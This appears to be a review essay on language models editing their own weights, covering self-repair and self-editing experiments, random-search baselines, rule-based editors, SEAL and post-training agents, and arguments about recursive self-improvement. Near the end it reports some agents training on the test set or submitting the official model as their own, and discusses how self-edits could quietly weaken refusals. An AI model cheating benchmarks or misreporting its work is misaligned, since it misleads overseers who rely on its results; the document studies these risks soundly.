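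The model first edited early layers, because the copy's activations seemed to grow from there, but those edits failed. It then found the damaged matrix by comparing the largest weights with typical ones. But it also decided that the damage was widespread, so it capped every weight in that matrix and 19 others at 15 times the median size.

This raised the copy's accuracy from 0 to 33 per cent. When Fan and colleagues applied only the change to the matrix the model had identified, accuracy reached 55 per cent. With only the other 19 changes, the copy solved one problem in 200, and adding them to the useful change lowered accuracy by 22 points. The model found the right matrix but was wrong about the rest. Its tests compared the edited copy only with the damaged one, so any improvement looked good.

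The repair worked by making the noise small enough for the rest of the network to work despite it. Capping cut the overall size of the repaired rows from 825 to about 40, compared with 3.85 originally, but the rows still had almost no similarity to the originals (a cosine of 0.002). The repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image questions that the model had not tested, from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the intact model.

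The fault was deliberately severe. Noise 20 or 60 times the usual spread left accuracy close to normal, and the noise that broke the model also produced outlying weights that a simple check could find. The experiment shows that the 27-billion-weight model can carry out such a check and act on the result. It provides less evidence about faults that leave no outliers.

### What the smaller models did

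The smaller models had the same tasks and tools, but none of them improved or repaired itself. The 2-billion-weight model made no edits. Its code failed nine times in ten, and it once described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its attention weights. In each of its 17 comparisons, the edited version solved nothing and the original solved 40 to 50 per cent. The model still kept adding changes until they covered 240 tensors, and undid them only at the end.

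The 9-billion-weight model also added noise. It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the test could not reveal any loss of ability. The model concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. Its accuracy on new problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero.

In the repair task, the same model printed the spread of every MLP output matrix. The damaged matrix's spread was about eight times as large as any other, but the model did not comment on it. The obstacle was the model's inability to interpret information it already had.

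Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to rewrite themselves emerges with scale. The repair results support this, although they come from only one session per model size. The evidence from the models' edits of their own intact weights is weaker. Under the 16,384-token limit used for all four sizes, the largest model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with a shorter limit and tests that needed less compute, and the smaller models were never given those conditions.

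### Editing over several generations

Zhang and Li let the edited model write the next edit. In each generation, the current version of Qwen3.8-27B answers 500 new maths problems four times each. Eight independent sessions of the same model study the model's answers, weights and activations, and each session writes a program that constructs one edit. An edit can change a matrix by at most a tenth of its overall size. The software scores all eight edits on 500 hidden problems and merges the best one into the weights if it beats the current model.

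The prompt again suggests the projection edit, this time with the direction computed from right and wrong answers. Zhang and Li print an example program of this kind but not the programs that their procedure accepted, so readers cannot tell what the successful edits changed or whether they resembled the suggested one.

Accuracy on the gate set rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent, with gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points in the first four generations and none in the fifth. On 500 test problems not used in the procedure, accuracy rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

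Picking the best of eight inflates the gains on the gate set. Suppose that none of the eight edits had any effect and that the measured gain of each varied by chance with a standard error of *s*. The best would then show an average gain of about

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k\le 8}\hat\Delta_k\Big] \approx 1.42\,s$$

In Fan and colleagues' final test, which had nearly as many problems and twice as many answers to each, *s* was roughly 0.8 points. If it was similar here, then even if every edit were useless, the best one would appear to gain about 1.1 points in the first generation, close to the observed 1.20. Later gains would shrink because each new edit has to beat a score already raised by luck.

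The test problems do not have this flaw, so the 1.45-point gain on them is better evidence, though it is only about 60 per cent of the gain on the gate set. Zhang and Li give no confidence interval, but a standard error of 0.8 points would put the lower end of a 95 per cent interval at about zero. The self-written edits may well have helped a little, but they may also have had no effect.

It also has no random-edit baseline and no comparison with an editor that keeps its original weights. Without these, only the scores support the claim that the editor improves along with the model it edits. Zhang and Li take the second-largest gain, which came in the fourth generation, as a sign that the edited model remained an effective editor, but random variation could produce the same sequence of gains.

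### Random edits as a comparison

Of the three groups, only Ling and colleagues compare their model's edits with random ones. Their editor, Qwen3.5-0.8B, cannot run code. It picks a tensor from a list, receives some statistics and sample values, and fills in a form that specifies a block of weights and an operation, such as zeroing the block, scaling it or adding a number to it. Software applies each edit to a copy of the model, tests the copy on two batches of practice questions, and keeps the edit if the copy gets enough more questions right and does no worse on either batch. The edited model then proposes the next edit.

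In the best results, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 11.8 to 61.0 per cent, and to 62.2 per cent when an already improved model kept editing itself for eight more rounds. On MATH500 it rose from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent. One model reached 24.2 per cent on MATH500 after changing only 16 numbers.

These are the best models from 12 or 24 runs per setting. Ling and colleagues also chose some runs in advance and tested them regardless of how they turned out. In the main setting, these runs gained an average of 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 points on MATH500. So an ordinary run still improved the model, but by far less than the best runs did.

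The editor understood little about the edit that produced the 61.0 per cent model. It read two tensors in layer 0, the second of which had a mean of −1.979. It multiplied part of the first tensor by −1.979 and added −1.979 to all 16 entries of the second. It claimed that someone had wrongly scaled the weights by this number and that the edit would undo the scaling. But the edit multiplied by −1.979, and undoing the scaling would require dividing by it. Even so, the number of correct answers out of 128 rose from 12 to 78 on one practice batch and from 20 to 87 on the other.

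Of 11,580 proposed edits, 69 per cent broke the rules, mostly by repeating an earlier edit or rescaling a whole tensor. The editor never used the operation that removes a direction. Between 9 and 28 per cent of the numbers in its valid edits exactly matched a statistic it had just seen. Its explanations were often empty, about a different block of weights, or unrelated to weights.

The editor's choice of layer depended heavily on the order of the list. When the list ran from the first layer to the last, 62 per cent of valid edits were in layer 0, which holds 4.4 per cent of the tensors, compared with 2.9 per cent when the list was in random order. The preference for layer 0 appeared in the first proposal of each round, before the editor had seen any results from that round. Layer 0 was a good place to edit, and all 15 of the selected models that used the ordered list had changed the same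 16 forgetting parameters there, which the editor found because they were near the top of the list.

For the random search, Ling and colleagues replaced the editor with a program that drew the tensor, position, operation and number at random. Everything else stayed the same, including the randomly ordered list.

| Best model, randomly ordered list | GSM8K (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 12.5 | 6.9 |
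| Model edits itself | 31.9 | 17.3 |
| Random search, same budget | 32.8 | No improvement |
| Random search, larger budget | Not better | 13.6 |

The budget in the last row was about 70 per cent larger on MATH500. Random search matched the model on GSM8K but fell behind on MATH500, so the model's proposals were somewhat better than chance on at least one of the two tests. Ling and colleagues see no sign that the model did better because it knew why its edits worked. Using the original weights as the editor throughout gave similar results on average, so changing the editor along with the solver brought no clear benefit.

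The 61.0 and 62.2 per cent results have no such control, because both used the ordered list and Ling and colleagues did not run random search with it. They designed the ordered list after seeing the results of the random list. A fair control would have to imitate the model's tendency to choose the first entries, for instance by drawing most random edits from layer 0. If that worked as well as the model, the order of the list would explain the results.

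They also tested 352 random edits for each dataset, each applied on its own. On GSM8K, 78 edits lowered the score by more than repeated sampling would usually explain, and 24 raised it by more. About 18 of 352 edits with no real effect would appear to raise the score this much by chance, so probably only a few of the 24 helped. The best random edit, which multiplied 4,096 weights by −2, scored 22.3 per cent on the GSM8K test. This is about the same as the 22.0 per cent scored by the simpler of the two edits that GPT-6 Astra had designed for the same model, which sets 256 columns of a matrix to zero. Astra's stronger edit, which removes a direction computed from activations, scored 66.9 per cent, far above any random edit, so the information from activations clearly mattered here.

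### Gains from finishing the answer

Crude edits work partly because the models were failing in an unusual way. The unedited Qwen3.5-0.8B rarely finishes an answer because it repeats itself, and Ling and colleagues found that almost every answer an edit corrected was one the original model had never finished. Across all their models, accuracy fell almost linearly as the share of unfinished answers rose. Any change that stops the repetition without damaging the rest of the network can therefore produce a large gain in accuracy, and a random search needs to find only one of many such changes.

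The same explanation fits Fan and colleagues' larger model. They count an answer as wrong if it runs out of tokens, so accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the share of finished answers that are correct:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{finished})$$

Their figures for the two significant edits from the eight sessions make it possible to separate the two factors. The last column shows the second divided by the first.

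| Version of the 27-billion-weight model | Finished (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 66.4 | 57.2 | 86.1 |
| Edit from session 2 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 86.1 |
| Edit from session 8 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 86.3 |

After the edits, the model finished more answers, but the finished answers were no more accurate. By Fan and colleagues' measure, 33.6 per cent of the unedited model's answers ran out of tokens but only 5.6 per cent ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished answers were evidently too long for the limit. A higher limit might let the model finish some of these without any edit, but it would take more computation.

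Finishing on time is an improvement for anyone who uses the model, and the accuracy of finished answers did not drop, so the edits did not work by cutting off answers that would have been right. But failing to finish on time is a single, very visible weakness that could be fixed in many ways. The successful edits to Qwen3.5-0.8B lowered the forgetting parameters in layer 0, which should make that layer forget more slowly, while the 27-billion-weight model raised a related parameter in 48 layers to forget faster. Both could be right, since the models differ in size and the edits were made to different sets of layers. But opposite changes to similar parameters fixed similar problems, which suggests that neither editor needed a precise diagnosis.

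Zhang and Li do not report how many answers ran out of tokens before and after their edits. Their limit was also 16,384 tokens, so some or all of the gain could come from fewer unfinished answers. Their editor had access to how often its answers ran out of tokens, so this failure was an obvious target.

### Editing by fixed rules

If the same few remedies recur, a program could apply them without a language model. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) describes such a program. It measures the weights and activations using only forward passes, uses fixed thresholds to choose from a short list of edits, and undoes any edit that fails a test on separate problems. The list includes capping outlying weights, removing a direction and adjusting the rate of forgetting, which together cover the main edits that Fan and colleagues' model found for itself.

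Yao compared this program with language models that could write and run code. The task was to repair damaged networks, and a repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80 per cent of the lost accuracy.

| Damaged network | Fixed rules | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with 50,000 weights | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Vision model with 86 million weights | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

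The rules took less than a second per repair, and Qwen3.8-27B took about two minutes. To test whether faulty code explained the difference, Yao gave Qwen the program's tools, so that it only had to choose among them. In 18 trials with six kinds of hidden fault, Qwen chose correctly 6 times and the fixed rules did so 15 times. Qwen reliably recognised outlying weights, the fault that Fan and colleagues had planted, but missed most of the others.

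The language models had at most three turns in the repair trials, while Fan and colleagues allowed 160, and none of them was repairing a copy of itself. The comparison also favours the rules because Yao designed them with a list of faults in mind. The rules failed all three trials with a backdoor, a planted response to a secret trigger. Trying every edit on the list was no better than the rules at choosing the right edit overall, though it reached a higher average accuracy.

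For models that think too long, the most effective rule changes the output matrix. The score of the marker that ends the reasoning is the product of that marker's row *w* in the matrix and the final activation *h*. The program adds a multiple of a direction *d* to that row, which changes the score by

$$(w + \gamma d)^{\top}h - w^{\top}h = \gamma\,d^{\top}h$$

It computes *d* from the activations in the repetitive final parts of eight practice answers, after removing whatever they share with normal reasoning. For example, if *d* is (0, 1) and γ is 2, a repetitive activation of (2, 3) raises the marker's score by 6, while a normal activation of (2, 0) leaves it unchanged. The model therefore becomes more likely to stop when it is repeating itself, but not when it is reasoning normally.

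The next table shows the effect on 128 GSM8K questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens. MeZO, an existing method that changes weights in random directions and uses the resulting scores to choose its next step, had the same number of forward passes.

| Model | Unedited (%) | MeZO (%) | Fixed rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.1 | 10.9 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 21.9 | 21.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8 | 28.1 | 62.5 |

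These gains are not directly comparable with those of the self-editing models. Fan and colleagues and Ling and colleagues both forbade edits to the output matrix, where the most direct fix lies, and the tight token limit makes stopping early unusually helpful. Still, the rules improved the 4- and 9-billion-weight models, the same sizes that broke when they tried to edit their own weights. The rules chose a direction from measured activations, so information from inside the network was useful even though no language model interpreted it.

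Fixed rules work only for failures their designer foresaw. On GLM-Z1-9B, which writes the end-of-reasoning marker as three ordinary tokens, Yao's program found no edit that passed its tests, so it left the weights unchanged. A language model could in principle detect the difference and devise another remedy. Fan and colleagues' 27-billion-weight model showed some of that flexibility when it abandoned its wrong guess about early layers and found the damaged matrix. But a fixed rule could also find that fault, and the larger gains on intact weights came from correcting a weakness for which rules already exist.

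## Is self-interpretation a step toward deliberate self-modification?

The models that improved their own weights relied heavily on trial and error, whereas early accounts of self-improving machines mostly assumed that the machine understands its own design. Fan and colleagues begin their study with Alan Turing's 1947 remark that a machine could learn from experience by altering its own instructions. I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described self-improvement as a repeating cycle. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every such task would design better machines than people can, and its successors would do better still. Good's argument requires the machine to be an excellent engineer but not to examine itself.

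Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, does have to examine itself. It is a program that holds a formal description of its own code and searches for proofs about it. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only once it has proved that the rewrite would help. If *u* is the measure of success that the program tries to maximise, the proof has to show roughly that

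$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{rewrite now}] > \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{keep searching}]$$

The program therefore knows the benefit of a rewrite before it changes anything.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "seed AI" to mean a system designed from the start to gain intelligence mainly by improving itself. It would understand its own source code and could modify it while preserving its goals.

A trained language model differs from such a program because training selects its weights for the behaviour they produce, and nobody writes comments on them. Programmers can change large programs because modules and programming languages let them ignore the machine code, but a network has no such layers between its weights and its behaviour. A model that opens its own weight file sees the same unlabelled numbers as a human researcher, and having those weights doesn't by itself give it the skill to edit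 them.

One reply is that weights resemble compiled code. On this view, a language model's source code is its architecture, its training data, the training program and the software that runs the finished model. A model can read and change all of these as text, so the opacity of its weights blocks only one way for it to improve itself.

Another reply is that better interpretability could remove the opacity. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* warns of an AI that understands itself better than people do, converts itself into an explicit algorithm and then improves the algorithm without expensive training. This depends on how far an algorithm can compress what a network has learned. If the algorithm were nearly as large as the weights, improving it might be no easier. Goworek and colleagues obtained only one complete translation, of a small, sparse network that GPT-6 Astra had written.

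### Five abilities

To modify itself deliberately, a system has to detect a fault, locate its cause in the weights, predict what an edit will do, write the edit and verify the result. In the self-editing studies, researchers and their software did part of this work.

| Ability | What the researchers or their software supplied | Evidence that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fault | Graded answers and counts of unfinished ones | Strong for faults that show in the text |
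| Locate the cause | Suggested methods and ready-made functions | Good for crude damage, weak otherwise |
| Predict an edit's effect | Test runs in place of prediction | Very weak |
| Write the edit | Code tools, or a form to fill in | Strong |
| Verify the result | Answer keys, paired tests and hidden problems | Strong, but only for the measured score |

In Fan and colleagues' study, the software gave the 27-billion-parameter model two figures before its first turn: how many answers ran out of tokens and how often the finished ones were right. The model's diagnosis, that its reasoning was sound but did not stop in time, followed from these figures. Faults that don't show in the text are much harder to detect. Even with a prompt that told it what to look for, Claude Opus 4.1 reported only about a fifth of the concepts Lindsey injected into its activations.

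When an edit fails to fix an ordinary fault, the model may be bad at rewriting weights, or the fault may have no cause that a rewrite can remove. To rule out the second explanation, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of the model, so they knew that a repair existed. The model found the damaged matrix but also flagged 19 healthy ones. Several different fixes stopped Qwen3.5-0.8B's looping, which suggests that ordinary faults may not have a single location.

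The classical idea of self-modification depends most on a model's ability to predict the effects of its edits, the ability with the least evidence. The three self-editing studies compare scores before and after an edit, but they do not compare the expected effect with the actual one. Their records suggest that the models' expectations were often wrong. For example, the 27-billion-weight model's activations had pointed to the late layers, but its edits there mostly did harm.

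In Ling and colleagues' study, the software kept only 12 per cent of the valid edits, which amounted to about one in 27 proposals. With the randomly ordered list, more than 40 per cent of the rounds that kept an edit still lowered accuracy on separate validation questions.

Marasini and colleagues conclude from the WeightBench results that models lack the precision to patch large language models without severe side effects. The most direct test of prediction is still Li and colleagues' activation patching task, which involved temporary swaps of activations, not lasting edits.

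In a proper test, the model would record a prediction before each trial of how much the edit will change the score. Researchers would then check whether these predictions are more accurate than assuming that no edit changes the score.

Only the smallest of Fan and colleagues' four models mostly failed to write code that ran. In the sessions on their own weights, 88 per cent of the 4-billion-weight model's code runs worked, as did 63 per cent of the 9-billion-weight model's. The 27-billion-weight model's rates were 75 and 88 per cent in its first two sessions. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models could therefore write edits, but the edits they chose were harmful.

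**Verifying.** In place of the Gödel machine's proof, Fan and colleagues use paired tests, which give both versions of the model the same problems and random seeds. For problem *i*, *dᵢ* is the share of answers that the edited model gets right minus the share that the original gets right. The estimated gain is the average of these differences over *m* problems, and its standard error depends on their standard deviation *s*:

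$$\text{gain} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m}{m}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If the edited model scores 0.5 higher on two of four problems and the same on the other two, the estimated gain is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.14.

A test like this works without any understanding of the edit, but it needs many more answers when gains are small. With 490 problems and eight answers to each, the standard error was roughly 0.8 points, so the test could not reliably detect a real gain of 0.2 points. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would take 64 times as many problems, or about 250,000 answers. Predicting which edits are worth testing would matter more once the easy gains had been found.

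### Changing weights through ordinary training

Ordinary training locates and predicts by calculus. For each weight, it computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in that weight. Together these numbers form the gradient, which predicts the effect of any small change Δ to the weights θ:

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\Delta$$

If the gradient for two weights is (−2, 0.5), raising the first by 0.1 should lower the loss by about 0.2. The self-editing studies ban gradients to see what a model can work out for itself, but this also removes the best available predictor of how an edit will change the loss. Gradients only predict the loss on the training examples, though. Someone still has to choose those examples, and a language model can do that without reading any weights.

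In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this choice with a method called SEAL. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the passage and the list then changes the model's weights. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward for the list. An outer loop trains the model on its most successful lists, so that it learns to write text that is useful for its own training.

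| Text used for fine-tuning | One passage (%) | 200 passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

In a second experiment, Llama 3.2 1B chose settings for its own fine-tuning on coloured-grid puzzles, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples. SEAL training raised its success rate from 20 to 72.5 per cent. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had kept only puzzles that a human-designed procedure could solve.

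SEAL involves some self-knowledge, but only about effects. The model learns from rewards which kinds of text teach it well. This depends on its current weights, and Zweiger and colleagues note that rewards recorded for an earlier version can become out of date. Ideally the model would see its weights when writing a self-edit, but they consider it infeasible to put the weights into the prompt. Each trial takes 30 to 45 seconds because the software has to fine-tune and test a whole model. When the model took in one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined.

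According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including the software around the model. In SEAL, the model can specify only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure then updates the weights.

Agents that run post-training have much more freedom. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small base model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one high-end processor. The agents had to find data and write the training code themselves. The overall score was a weighted average across four base models and seven tests, from school maths to medical advice. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 for the base models and 51.1 for their developers' official post-trained versions. The base models scored 18.1 when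 the prompt included a few worked examples, so much of the agents' improvement may have come from teaching the models the expected format.

Rank and colleagues print a condensed account of a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma 3 4B to write short programs. Claude's first attempt at training was too slow and ran out of time. Claude then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, later raised it to 30,000, and improved Gemma's score from 0 to 37.3 per cent in just over nine hours. Claude did not examine a weight or an activation in any of the printed steps.

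Newer agents do better. On Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores of 36.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 4.5 for the base model and 44.8 for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official version at calling software functions, scoring 93.5 per cent against 84. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce many such tasks, so that models can learn to do post-training from recorded attempts.

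These agents trained models much smaller than themselves, so this is not yet self-improvement. But a developer could let its current model train the next one, and the cycle Good described would not require self-interpretation.

### A necessary step?

Fan and colleagues call self-rewriting "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement". They argue that training requires gradients and separate infrastructure, while self-rewriting needs only the ability to run the model. A deployed model could therefore keep improving between tasks, much as people learn while they work. An edit adds no extra computation to each answer, and people can read it as a short program and undo it.

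These are good reasons to want self-rewriting, but they don't make it necessary. SEAL and the post-training agents already improve models by ordinary training, using infrastructure available to anyone able to build a frontier model. Self-rewriting might still matter where there is no suitable training data, such as when correcting a habit that people can describe but not measure. None of the three self-editing studies tested such a case.

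Ling and colleagues regard self-editing as a promising path to recursive self-improvement, but describe their own system as a search in which the model only proposes edits. In longer runs, the best models kept improving, but runs that the researchers had chosen in advance mostly stalled. On GSM8K, the best of these slipped from 53.3 to 51.6 per cent between the fourth and eighth additional rounds. On MATH500, one gained three points over eight rounds, one ended where it began and one fell from 28.4 to 23.4 per cent. More rounds gave the search more chances to find a good edit, but the model did not get better at proposing edits, as recursive self-improvement would require.

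The researchers suggest giving the model tools for analysing weights, training it to propose edits, and choosing problems deeper than repetition. Zhang and Li are more optimistic. They claim that their edited model kept writing useful edits, but its gains are small enough that they could be partly due to chance.

Yao argues that fixed rules can replace the language model for the main kinds of edit. Ahmed warns that an edit that raises a score may come from search, so claims of understanding need separate evidence that the model can read the weights. One response that Goworek and colleagues cite is a post on Sean Goedecke's blog titled *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. But self-improvement might not require superhuman skill, since a model as capable as a competent researcher could work on many edits at once.

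Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs capable of self-improvement would have very good reasons to avoid it, even though it may not be difficult. The weak evidence that models can predict the effects of their own edits suggests one such reason. A system that cares about its goals would be taking a risk if it edited itself without knowing whether the edit would change them. The experiments so far hardly test whether models would choose to edit themselves, because researchers told them to.

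### Whether an outside reader would do as well

Self-interpretation has no special role if another system can interpret and edit a model equally well, and the experiments mostly suggest that another system can. In Ling and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra's best edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B beat every edit the small model made to itself, by about 5 points on GSM8K and by 49.5 to 32.2 per cent on MATH500. Astra had better tools, so the comparison is only indicative, but nothing in it suggests that the small model gained an advantage from editing itself.

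The SEAL results are less clear. Before SEAL training, Qwen2.5-7B learned more from implications written by GPT-4.1 than from its own when trained on one passage, but slightly less when trained on 200. After SEAL training, Qwen learned most from its own implications in both cases, but GPT-4.1 had not had SEAL training. Zweiger and colleagues point out that a separate teacher model could learn to write the self-edits instead.

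In experiments, models read their own activations somewhat better than models from other families do, but their close relatives do about as well. The most useful reader may therefore be a copy or close relative of the model. In Fan and colleagues' repair experiment, an intact copy of a model edited a damaged one.

No stronger model is available to interpret the most capable one, so its developers would turn to the model itself as their best researcher. It could study a copy of its weights as it would study any other network, without introspecting on its current state. Some system must still interpret the weights if anyone wants to edit them with understanding, but that system doesn't need introspection.

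### Whether the ability will grow with scale

Fan and colleagues expect stronger models to be better at improving themselves, because only the largest of their four models succeeded. However, the four did not all work under the same conditions. In Ling and colleagues' study, a model smaller than any of the four improved itself when software restricted its choices and tested every edit. How large a model must be to improve itself therefore depends on how much of the work the software does.

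Fan and colleagues give a narrower account, in which size contributed "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself". The larger model read its failures before it changed anything and used its test results to choose the next step. This skill at experimental work will probably keep improving, as it has in other kinds of research that agents do. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 9.9 per cent, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored 17.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 23.2. Newer models also identify small networks from their weights far more reliably than those of late 2025.

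However, self-editing gets harder as a model grows, because the model has a larger network to understand. The 27-billion-weight model has about 34 times as many weights as the 0.8-billion-weight one. Larger models may also have fewer crude faults to fix. On maths problems, self-editing improved the smaller model by up to 50 points and the larger one by up to 6.6, although the tests differed. Better editors will therefore help only if their skill grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

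### Effects outside mathematics

In all three self-editing studies, the score gains from editing intact weights were in mathematics. Fan and colleagues used images only to test the repair of the damaged copy, and Zhang and Li leave other subjects for future work. Ling and colleagues warn that self-editing may introduce behaviour that a maths test does not measure.

The projection edit shows how this could happen. It weakens what a matrix *W* writes along a direction *u*, but *u* may overlap with a direction *r* that matters for something else, such as refusing harmful requests. If both have length one, the edit also changes what the matrix writes along *r*:

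$$r^{\top}W' = r^{\top}W - \alpha\,(r^{\top}u)\,u^{\top}W$$

Suppose the overlap *r*ᵀ*u* is 0.3, α is 1, and for some text the matrix writes 5 along *u* and 4 along *r*. After the edit it writes 4 − 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 along *r*. The maths score could rise while the model became less likely to refuse, and neither the model nor its software would detect the change in refusals.

Broader tests are possible. Takehi and colleagues found that Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B also improved its ability to follow instructions. Yao's program rejects an edit if the score on a separate set of problems falls too far. Yao also derived one edit from maths answers and tested it on programming problems, where it scored 14.6 points higher than a method that forces the model to stop reasoning. These checks cover skills with clear right answers, so they provide little evidence about honesty or the handling of dangerous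 requests.

It also matters who runs the tests. Some agents on PostTrainBench trained on the test set or submitted the official model instead of their own, so Rank and colleagues used another model to detect cheating. Zhang and Li hide the deciding problems from the editor and never rely on its judgement. In the repair experiment, Fan and colleagues left the files holding the original weights accessible, though they report that the model never opened them.

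Fan and colleagues want people to evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as performance, and to approve it before use. Their most successful edit, adding 0.5 to one parameter in 48 layers, is easy to read and undo. But a reviewer could not tell from the edit how the model's behaviour had changed, so they would have to test the behaviours that matter before approving it.
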